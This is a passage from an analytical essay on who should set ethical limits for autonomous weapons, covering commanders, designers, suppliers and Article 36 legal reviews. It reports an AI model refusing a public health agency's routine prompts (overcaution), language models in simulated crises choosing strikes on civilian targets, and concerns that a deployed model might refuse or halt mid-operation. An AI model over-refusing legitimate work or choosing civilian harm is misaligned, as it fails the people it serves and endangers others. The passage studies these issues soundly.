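A commander's values may differ from the public's even when there is plenty of time. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports an experiment in which participants played a deployed commander who had to decide whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into a military camp. About 80 percent of the military participants refused, while the civilian participants split about equally. The soldiers tended to justify refusal by its longer-term effects on the deployment, and they may have been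 right about the danger to the camp. If the two groups give refugees such different weight, more time to decide would not bring a commander's priorities in line with society's.

### Advice from a machine

When time is short, software will usually give the commander estimates of harm and may propose the limits themselves. It also creates some of the time pressure. In the American war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used a targeting system called Maven to give commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing warned that such targeting may be too fast for people to check. Advocates reply that the software makes strikes more accurate, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found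 no evidence that Maven had done so or had reduced harm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers trust machine advice too much. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

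In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice and civilians in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians. The cadets' results are encouraging, though the study cannot show that military training caused the difference. It also cannot show the effect of time pressure, because all participants worked under it.

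Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as civilians. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, and the number of trials they analysed closely matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice. A cadet who started with the right answer, received advice that agreed and kept that answer therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

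Setting a limit is more like estimating a quantity than identifying an aircraft, and the best recent evidence on estimation comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and with an AI estimate two weeks later, each time doing half the images under a time limit. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. Average reliance on the AI, where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one.

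Suppose officers behaved like these pathologists. A commander at the gate would cap expected civilian deaths at 0.5 without help, but the drafting software proposes 2.5. The commander would then settle on about 1.46 with plenty of time, or about 1.58 in a hurry. Firing carries 0.6 expected deaths, so either figure permits a shot that the commander's own cap would have forbidden. The suggestion raises the cap by 0.96 and haste by only another 0.12, so whoever chose the suggested number affects the cap more than time pressure does.

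Other studies also suggest that extra time helps only partly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises research in which participants were more likely to accept an AI recommendation when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more good advice, and higher stakes tended to make people defer more to a system that was wrong. None of these experiments asked officers to write limits for a weapon, which is what a test of the TNO clause would require.

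### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 flew towards the ship. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what the aircraft was, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

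The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and weapons. Its data were accurate, and the airliner was climbing. But a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

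Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the civilian airliner in this case and the crew rejected the identification. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. The crew misread accurate data rather than rejecting a correct identification.

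This supports the worry about haste better than the laboratory studies do, though for a different reason. The pressure distorted the information that reached Rogers, but there is no sign that it changed how much he valued civilian lives. With an hour's notice, somebody could have checked the altitude. A machine that took the altitude directly from the radar would have had the right number.

Whether such a machine would have held fire depends on its limits. The revised rules of engagement for American commanders in the Gulf stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it a fighter, and Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way under that label alone. The default therefore favoured firing on an unknown aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching. An autonomous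 system with the same default could have shot down the airliner even with perfect data on its altitude.

### Deciding before the hurry starts

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders think through their decisions in advance and record them in an "advance control directive". The model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding, if they later become unable to decide. Through such a document, a person's considered decision can govern what others do later. It carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts than if it rests on a single conversation.

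For an autonomous weapon, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They build a digital copy of the battlefield and decide which situations to rehearse.
2. They rehearse at a speed people can follow. A cyber defence that acts in milliseconds runs in slow motion, so the commander can examine each decision, while an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks runs fast, so that nobody's attention drifts. The team can also feed in false sensor readings and delayed messages.
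3. They write the directive. It covers the system's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, its legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It also separates what the manufacturer answers for from what the commander answers for.
4. The commander signs. More senior officers need only a summary of the main decision points, but they accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.
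5. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within them and keeps a record. After an incident, lawyers examine the directive, and planners use the lessons in the next one.

This could reduce the kind of trouble that occurred on the Vincennes, since a team with a week to think might notice that an unanswered radio call is poor evidence of an attack. Devitt adds that an officer who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information has not really made the decision, and so cannot bear moral responsibility for it.

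Devitt acknowledges a great deal of evidence suggesting that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot imagine every situation. She replies that a machine's goals will not change and that people can restrict it to tasks they can plan. Her less controversial examples include robots that search a collapsed mine. Australia, her case study, has not adopted the idea.

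The analogy is weakest on consent. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander accepts risks to other people. Devitt points out that commanders also risk legal consequences or lasting moral distress themselves. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not mean that the people living near the target have consented.

The most serious difficulty is a situation that nobody rehearsed. Suppose a team rehearses attacks on missile launchers hidden among parked lorries, by day, in fog and with a failing camera. On the night of the mission, a launcher pulls in among lorries full of evacuees who have stopped to sleep. A human crew might wonder why so many lorries were parked in such a remote place. The system finds a close match with a rehearsed scene and attacks. An instruction to hold fire when nothing matches is useful, but it would not prevent this attack, because the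 system matched the scene to the wrong scenario.

A directive also cannot help an officer who has nothing prepared an hour before launch, because the rehearsals take many hours. But Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of documents for each weapon, and a hurried commander could start from one of those.

### Choosing, tightening and loosening

With such a library, the commander could use an approved template unchanged, tighten one of its limits, or loosen one. The TNO clause treats these as the same power, but they need different authority.

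Choosing a template needs no new permission because someone with authority has already approved it. Heijnen and colleagues list a similar method, in which a soldier calls up a predefined "play", such as area surveillance, during a mission. They also warn that methods for configuring a system just before a mission are still lacking.

The approval has to cover when a template may be used as well as its numerical limits. Suppose a template for hunting launchers near villages caps expected deaths at 0.1, and another, for defending a field hospital against rockets, caps them at 2. An officer who picks the hospital template for a hunt near a village raises the cap twentyfold without editing either template. Each template should specify the places, targets and kinds of mission it is for, and the system should reject it for any other use.

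A commander should be free to tighten a limit without asking anyone, because the duty to call off an excessive attack can arise at any moment and seeking permission first might take too long. The commander should only have to record a reason, as with a decision to hold fire.

A restriction that looks like tightening can increase the danger to civilians. At the gate, suppose the cap is 1 and the civilian weight is 13, so that the system chooses the barrier over the gun. If the commander then forbids the barrier because lowering it would block ambulances, the system will fire, and expected civilian deaths will rise from 0.1 to 0.6. A commander should therefore be free to tighten the limits by banning force, but not by banning milder alternatives to it.

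A commander who wants to loosen a limit needs prior authority from whoever set it. The commander's legal duty does not give them that authority, and they have the strongest reason to want the mission to succeed. The rule must also cover indirect loosening, such as reducing the weight on civilian harm or raising the reward for destroying the target. No superior can authorise a commander to break the law.

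One objection is that a commander may face an emergency with no superior within reach. Suppose a launcher is about to fire at a city, the cap forbids the drone to attack it, and the radio is dead. One answer is to authorise in advance a reserve template with a higher cap, to be used only if specified signs show that a launch is imminent. Another is to send a crew, since a limit on what the machine may decide alone does not have to bind a pilot who can look at the target and take responsibility for that attack. If neither a reserve template nor a crew is available, the launcher will fire on the city.

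This is also why the TNO clause is flawed. If no ethical terms exist, the commander has none to choose, tighten or loosen, and must invent every limit. A state that buys an autonomous weapon without setting those terms has caused the emergency itself.

### Safeguards for the hurried hour

A state could avoid that emergency by loading a strict default specification into every autonomous weapon before it leaves the depot. The default might forbid attacks on people, or any attack when a person is within 200 metres. One reason to make it strict is that the default on the Vincennes worked against the airliner. Another is that people tend to move toward a suggested number. If a commander inclined to cap expected deaths at 2.5 saw a default of 0, and relied on it as much as the pathologists did under time pressure, the commander would settle on about 1.15. But if the default is so strict that it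 prevents most useful missions, officers will ask for exceptions every day, and their superiors will soon stop reading the requests.

Any loosened limit should expire, perhaps after twelve hours. The timer has to run on the weapon in case the radio link is down. When time runs out, the system should return to the default limit rather than shut down in the air. Someone other than the original commander should approve any renewal, or a limit loosened for one night may last the whole campaign.

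A second signature sounds like a strong protection, but it depends on who signs and what they have seen. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the false report that the airliner was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The second officer should therefore look at the sensor data before hearing the first officer's conclusion, and should be free to refuse. (The general who, by Peter Gersten's account, approved every request for a higher casualty value added a signature but not much of a check.)

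For the same reason, commanders should write down their own figure before the software displays its suggestion. This takes longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* summarises an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first. Speed may matter more when shooting at an incoming missile, but an officer setting a cap for a whole mission can spare the extra minute.

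Finally, the system should keep a full record, since even senior officials can misunderstand an urgent decision soon after it. Crowe initially told the public that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's investigation found it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. For a hurried change to a specification, the record should include the old and new limits, the commander's first figure, the software's suggestion, the estimates on the screen and the time available. Without the estimates, an investigator could not tell whether an officer had been careless or had made a careful decision using bad data.

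## Should designers and suppliers set them?

Designers set part of every specification, whether or not anyone asks them to. A legislature can ban attacks on hospitals and a commander can cap expected deaths, but both limits depend on software. Its designers have already chosen what it can recognise, how it measures confidence and which settings an officer can change.

### Limits inside the software

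Software that recognises objects often divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels. Suppose the designer of a launcher-hunting drone supplied only "launcher", "tank", "lorry" and "car". The software must give one of those labels to a mobile crane with its boom folded, and the crane looks most like a launcher. The drone could then attack the crane because the designer left out a label for everything else, even though nobody decided that cranes were permitted targets.

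Training data can change what a commander's limit means without changing the number. Suppose the designer trained the software on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and that it recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 2 percent of lorries for launchers. Among pictures in that mix, a vehicle labelled a launcher really is one with probability

*0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02) = 0.98*

so the screen shows 98 percent. Now the drone searches a valley with 5 launchers and 500 lorries. On average it will label 4.75 launchers and 10 lorries as launchers, and the true probability is

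*4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 10) = 0.32*

A commander who demanded 95 percent confidence would see 98 percent on the screen and let the attacks go ahead, but about two in three of the vehicles hit would be lorries. The designer could correct the figure only with an estimate of how many lorries use the valley. The designer, working years earlier, doesn't have that estimate, though the commander's intelligence staff might.

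Designers also choose which settings exist, and an officer can only take the precautions that the controls allow. If the drone's menu offers a search area and a time limit but no way to mark one barn as off limits, an officer who knows that a family is sleeping there must either leave that part of the valley out of the search or risk harming them. Designers usually pick each setting's starting value too, which is likely to pull a hurried officer's choice towards it.

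### The Patriot missile in 2003

Choices of this kind were part of the reason Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the way it was flying. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the classification criteria were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match the threat from Iraq.

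The Patriot crew still had to decide whether to fire, and they had about a minute to do it. Their rules of engagement let them shoot in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The classification rule was one of several causes. The board thought the Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. But the board also believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

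On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record and reported in January 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which people can't sort the incoming objects fast enough. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

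The arithmetic is the same as in the valley. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in ten thousand for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms and nine real attacks. Designers who expected a barrage of missiles had little reason to worry about an error rate that low.

The panel recommended more operator oversight and control, which meant new software, displays and training. It also reported that exercises before the war had exposed poor identification of friendly aircraft, and that nobody had properly fixed the problem. More control would only partly help, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision. The crew also needed a narrower rule, and whoever wrote it had to combine the engineers' knowledge of the software with current intelligence about Iraq.

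### Limits that come with a language model

An engineer can at least read the rule a Patriot system uses to classify targets. But nobody can find the line in a language model that sets how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so the only way to learn its limits is to observe its behavior.

Drinkall used simulated crises to measure models' tolerance for civilian deaths and also compared the models with one another. Each crisis involved six fictional countries, all run by the same model, over 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a railway station. Each model played 30 crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

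| | LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini-2.5 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one strike on a civilian target | two in three | about one in three | one in six |
| Civilian targets struck per crisis | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per crisis | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, last five turns | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

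Multiplying the number of these strikes by the average deaths per strike gives roughly 590 expected civilian deaths per crisis for LLaMA-3.1 and 275 for Gemini-2.5. A planning staff that switched from Gemini-2.5 to LLaMA-3.1, perhaps because its supplier was cheaper, would have more than doubled the simulated deaths, even with the same instructions.

Location mattered too, though less. In otherwise identical scenarios, Gemini-2.5 chose about 1.8 times as many dual-use targets when the crisis was in the Middle East as when it was in the South China Sea. A commander would be unlikely to approve a rule that varied by region in this way. Most of the other regional differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

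There are several reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged the models to use it. The expected deaths for each kind of target are averaged from only three historical attacks. One model played all six countries, so it was partly responding to its own aggression. No officers played the same crises, so the test cannot show whether the models were more violent than people would have been. A force choosing among today's models would have to run its own test.

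Drinkall's main conclusion holds despite these problems. Choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, because models given the same instructions behaved differently. Retraining a model for military work might reduce the risk, but Drinkall thinks some of the tendencies would plausibly persist. One product on the American market, Defense LLaMA, is a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 that Scale AI adapted to suggest military plans.

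Asking a model whether it would obey an unlawful order is not enough of a check. Drinkall describes a test by Mavi and colleagues that did this and counted refusals. That count would miss a model that refuses an explicit order to bomb a hospital but, ten turns into a crisis, proposes a strike on a railway station with 30 expected deaths.

### What designers know and what they lack

The case for giving designers a larger role is practical. They have years to think about a limit, while a commander may have an hour. They can run the car-bomb scenario at the gate a hundred thousand times and discover that the cameras fail in heavy rain. They are also the most likely to know that the 98 percent on the screen is based on having as many launchers as lorries.

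This qualifies designers to say where a system works. An engineer who has never tested a drone over snow should be able to forbid its use there, and can do so without judging what a civilian's life is worth.

Designers have no public mandate to choose the acceptable number of mistaken strikes. Their employer also has money at stake, and commercial pressure can push the limits either way. A company whose drone missed launchers in a sales trial has a reason to lower the confidence threshold, while one that fears a scandal has a reason to raise it. Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all removed bans on military use from their policies, and that each has contracts with the Pentagon. The public had no vote on the bans or on their removal.

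Designers also do not know the mission, so a limit that is sensible for most customers can obstruct a particular one. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some of the agency's prompts. A question about a dangerous virus may look alarming even when it is part of an epidemiologist's routine work. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem, but a unit under rocket attack would not have had time to wait for a fix.

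The designer and someone with public authority can split the work of choosing a setting such as the confidence threshold. The designer measures how many launchers the system will miss and how many lorries it will hit at thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 percent. The person with public authority then picks one of the three, and each puts their name to their own part.

### Limits in a contract

A supplier can also tell its customer what not to do with a product. This sets limits more openly than a hidden threshold does, because the customer can read the terms and dispute them. Anthropic and the US Department of War were in court over such a dispute in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

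American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used a version for national security work called Claude Gov. Claude has three layers of limits. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Second, the commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Third, users agree to a policy on permitted uses. The military's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

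That policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. An officer who broke the policy would have violated an agreement, but the policy itself would not have stopped the machine. The prohibition on autonomous warfare was therefore a hard constraint, in the sense used earlier, only if the model's training also happened to make it refuse.

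### What each side demanded

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

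The department held that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that Anthropic's terms amounted to a veto over military operations. As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer with a launcher about to fire could not wait for that call. Lin described the call as part of an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

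On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March the department issued formal designations under two procurement laws. In a supporting memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, and accused the company of using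 the talks for public relations.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Lin struck down one of them, along with the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no sound basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin also stressed that the department remains free to choose any supplier.

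On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow those two uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

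The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but on retaliation they reached opposite conclusions. They also concentrated on different dangers. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. That evidence is a strong answer to the fear of deliberate sabotage but a weaker one to the concern Katsas raised, because a model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse them without anyone at the company intervening.

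That concern applies to other suppliers too, however. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. Much the same is true of competing models, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before it enters service. The department answers that testing cannot replace trust in the supplier. If tests catch only some unwanted behaviour, a customer must rely on the maker for the rest. The judges disagreed about how far that justifies excluding a company, as opposed to buying from another.

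On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a computer industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, also objected that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the department's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force, but the wider bans are no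 longer in effect because Lin struck them down.

### Whether a company may say no

Apart from what the statutes allow, the dispute raises a question about authority. The government argues that voters choose a president and a legislature to decide how the country fights, and that the law already forbids some ways of fighting. On this view, a company that adds its own prohibitions lets directors whom the public cannot remove overrule elected officials. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in an April post that MeriTalk quoted that military authority and operational control belong to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company".

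The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes a more careful version of this argument in a brief it filed for the government in the appeal. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This objection has some merit, because a force that has trained its staff and built its planning tools around one model cannot replace it quickly. A restriction that was easy to reject before the purchase is then hard to escape. But the objection applies most strongly to a supplier that adds limits later. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare had been in the department's usage policy throughout, and it was the department that asked to change the terms.

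The usual reply is that refusing to sell is different from giving orders. If a crane maker won't rent out a ten-tonne crane for a fifteen-tonne load, the builder still runs the site and can hire a bigger crane. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. If that is true, one company's refusal cannot determine how the United States fights.

This reply is strongest when the refusal rests on safety. Permitting "all lawful uses" does not fully settle the limits, because whether an autonomous attack is lawful depends partly on whether the machine can tell a soldier from a farmer. The supplier has evidence about that, and so does the department, which tests the models itself and knows its own operations. Neither can settle the matter merely by asserting its expertise. A reasonable arrangement would let the supplier state what it believes the model cannot do safely, and require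 an official who disagrees to record the tests that justify going ahead.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance mostly concerns rights and the adequacy of the law, on which engineers have no special authority. A company can still decline to take part, just as a person can turn down a job on moral grounds, but its refusal does not settle what the state may do. A legislature that shared the company's view could write the same limits into law, where they would bind every supplier and commander.

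When there is little competition, a supplier's refusal comes close to governing. If only three companies in the world can make a model good enough for a task and all three prohibit that use, they have in effect set national policy. If one of them agrees to sell, the other two companies' prohibitions do not protect civilians. Civilians' protection then depends on how many suppliers there are and what each will accept, which is a poor way for a state to choose its limits, even when the limits themselves are good.

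## What must be reviewed before the system is used?

A parliament, a commander or a supplier can write an unlawful limit, so somebody has to check the limits before the weapon is used. The main legal tool for this is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review.

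The duty to review a weapon begins when a state studies or develops it, so that the state can drop an unlawful design before spending much on it. A state that buys a weapon has the same duty and cannot simply rely on the seller's review, because the seller may have joined fewer treaties. The duty also covers new methods of warfare, which is important for autonomy. Suppose a drone has flown for ten years with an operator who approves every shot, and a software update then lets it fire without approval. Even with the same airframe and missile, this is a new way of using them, which should be enough to start a review.

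### What the reviewers ask

For most weapons the reviewers work through a short list of questions:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban the weapon or restrict its use, as treaties do for poison gas and blinding lasers?
2. Would the weapon by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, or is it indiscriminate by nature?
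4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

A rifle passes review easily because it can be aimed, and the soldier holding it is responsible for judging whether the person in the sights is a civilian. An autonomous weapon makes part of that judgement itself, so its reviewers must also ask whether a force can use it in the expected circumstances and still respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this point, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN expert group, would prohibit systems that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, as well as any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.

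Lawyers cannot answer that question from legal texts alone. In the valley with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, when the drone showed 98 percent confidence that a vehicle was a launcher, it was right only one time in three. A reviewer who saw the 98 percent figure and didn't ask what mix of vehicles it was based on would have approved a weapon that destroys two lorries for every launcher.

### Few known procedures

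The protocol lets each state choose its own reviewers and does not require it to publish their findings. Most states that conduct reviews give the work to defence ministry lawyers, who consult engineers, doctors and weapons specialists, so the ministry that wants the weapon usually also decides whether it is lawful.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but published surveys have generally found only about twenty with a known review procedure. Others may review weapons in secret or only when a difficult case comes up. Many buy all their weapons abroad and may have no staff who could test a targeting model.

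The United States and Turkey are among the states that never joined the protocol. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons as a matter of its own policy since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, also requires reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026, just before the UN experts adopted their report, that each state would conduct the reviews mentioned in it under its own obligations. Accepting the text, it added, did not mean accepting the reviews as settled customary law.

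States have a practical reason not to rely on this freedom. Customary law requires every state to distinguish civilians from combatants, whether or not it has joined the protocol. A state that has never tested whether its drone can tell a lorry from a launcher does not know whether it can meet that duty.

### The review comes before the limits

Reviewers judge a weapon by the use its makers and buyers expect. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation told the experts that the ICRC's commentaries accept an assessment based on a weapon's "normal, intended, or expected use in combat". This is sensible for a rifle, because anyone can murder a civilian with a lawful rifle, and a review that had to rule out every misuse would never approve any weapon.

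The standard can miss changes in how an autonomous weapon is used. Suppose lawyers review the launcher-hunting drone for daytime attacks in open desert, with a required probability of 99 percent, and find it lawful. Two years later, a commander sends it into a farming valley at night, lowers the required probability to 90 percent and caps expected deaths at 2. Because the weapon itself hasn't changed, nobody starts a new review, even though the lawyers based their finding on conditions that no longer hold.

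Legal advice before an attack cannot replace testing during the Article 36 review. A defender of the present system would answer that Article 36 was never meant to approve attacks, which other rules cover. Article 57 binds the people who plan the attack, and Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. This division of labour works when the adviser can understand what a choice will lead to, such as sending a bomber at noon instead of midnight. But an adviser cannot find out an hour before launch how many more lorries the drone will hit at night if the threshold drops from 99 to 90 percent, because only tests can show that.

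The review could close much of the gap by approving a range of settings for stated conditions instead of a single expected use. The drone's approval might cover desert and farmland, day and night, thresholds of at least 95 percent and caps of at most 0.5. The software would reject settings outside that range, and the commander's lawyer would only need to check whether the mission matched the stated conditions. The templates for hurried commanders could go through the same process, so that a lawyer had examined each one before it was needed.

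### How to review a range

A drone with ten settings, each with five positions, has 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Reviewers cannot examine them all, but for some settings they need only test the loosest position. If a drone attacks a lorry by mistake at a threshold of 99 percent, it would also have attacked that lorry at 95 percent, so a test at 95 percent reveals every mistake of this kind that the drone would make at 99.

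The same is true of the weight on civilian harm, for a less obvious reason. Write a plan's score as *G − wH*, where *H* is its expected civilian deaths, *w* is the civilian weight and *G* is everything else in the score. Suppose the system chooses plan 1 when the weight is *w* and plan 2 when somebody raises it to *v*. Each plan was at least as good as the other at the weight where the system chose it:

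*G₁ − wH₁ ≥ G₂ − wH₂*

*G₂ − vH₂ ≥ G₁ − vH₁*

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives

*(v − w)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0*

Since *v* is larger than *w*, plan 2 cannot have more expected civilian deaths than plan 1. If reviewers accept the expected harm at the gate with a weight of 10, they do not need to repeat the test at 13 or 20.

This shortcut holds only while the mission's rewards and the list of plans stay the same, and it covers only the deaths the software predicts. Reviewers should therefore fix the ratio between the mission's reward and the civilian weight, test what happens when milder options disappear, and check the harm estimates separately.

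### When does a change make a new weapon?

Weapons used to change slowly and in ways that were easy to notice, such as a new warhead or engine, but an engineer can now change which vehicles a drone attacks by uploading a file. Blycha and colleagues list this among the risks a defence organisation must address. They argue that if an update, retraining or learning in the field changes how a system behaves after its legal review, the duty to review should arise again, because "the reviewed system is no longer the system in use".

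Taken strictly, that would be unworkable. A force that needed a legal review for every security patch would either leave its weapons open to hackers or stop taking the reviews seriously. The UN draft of December 2025 sets a higher threshold for review, under which states should review changes that have a significant impact on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

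A change's significance is better judged by whether it takes the system outside what the reviewers examined than by its size. The table applies this test to the gate and the drone.

| Change | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The commander raises the civilian weight from 13 to 20 | The system at the gate still raises the barrier | A record is enough |
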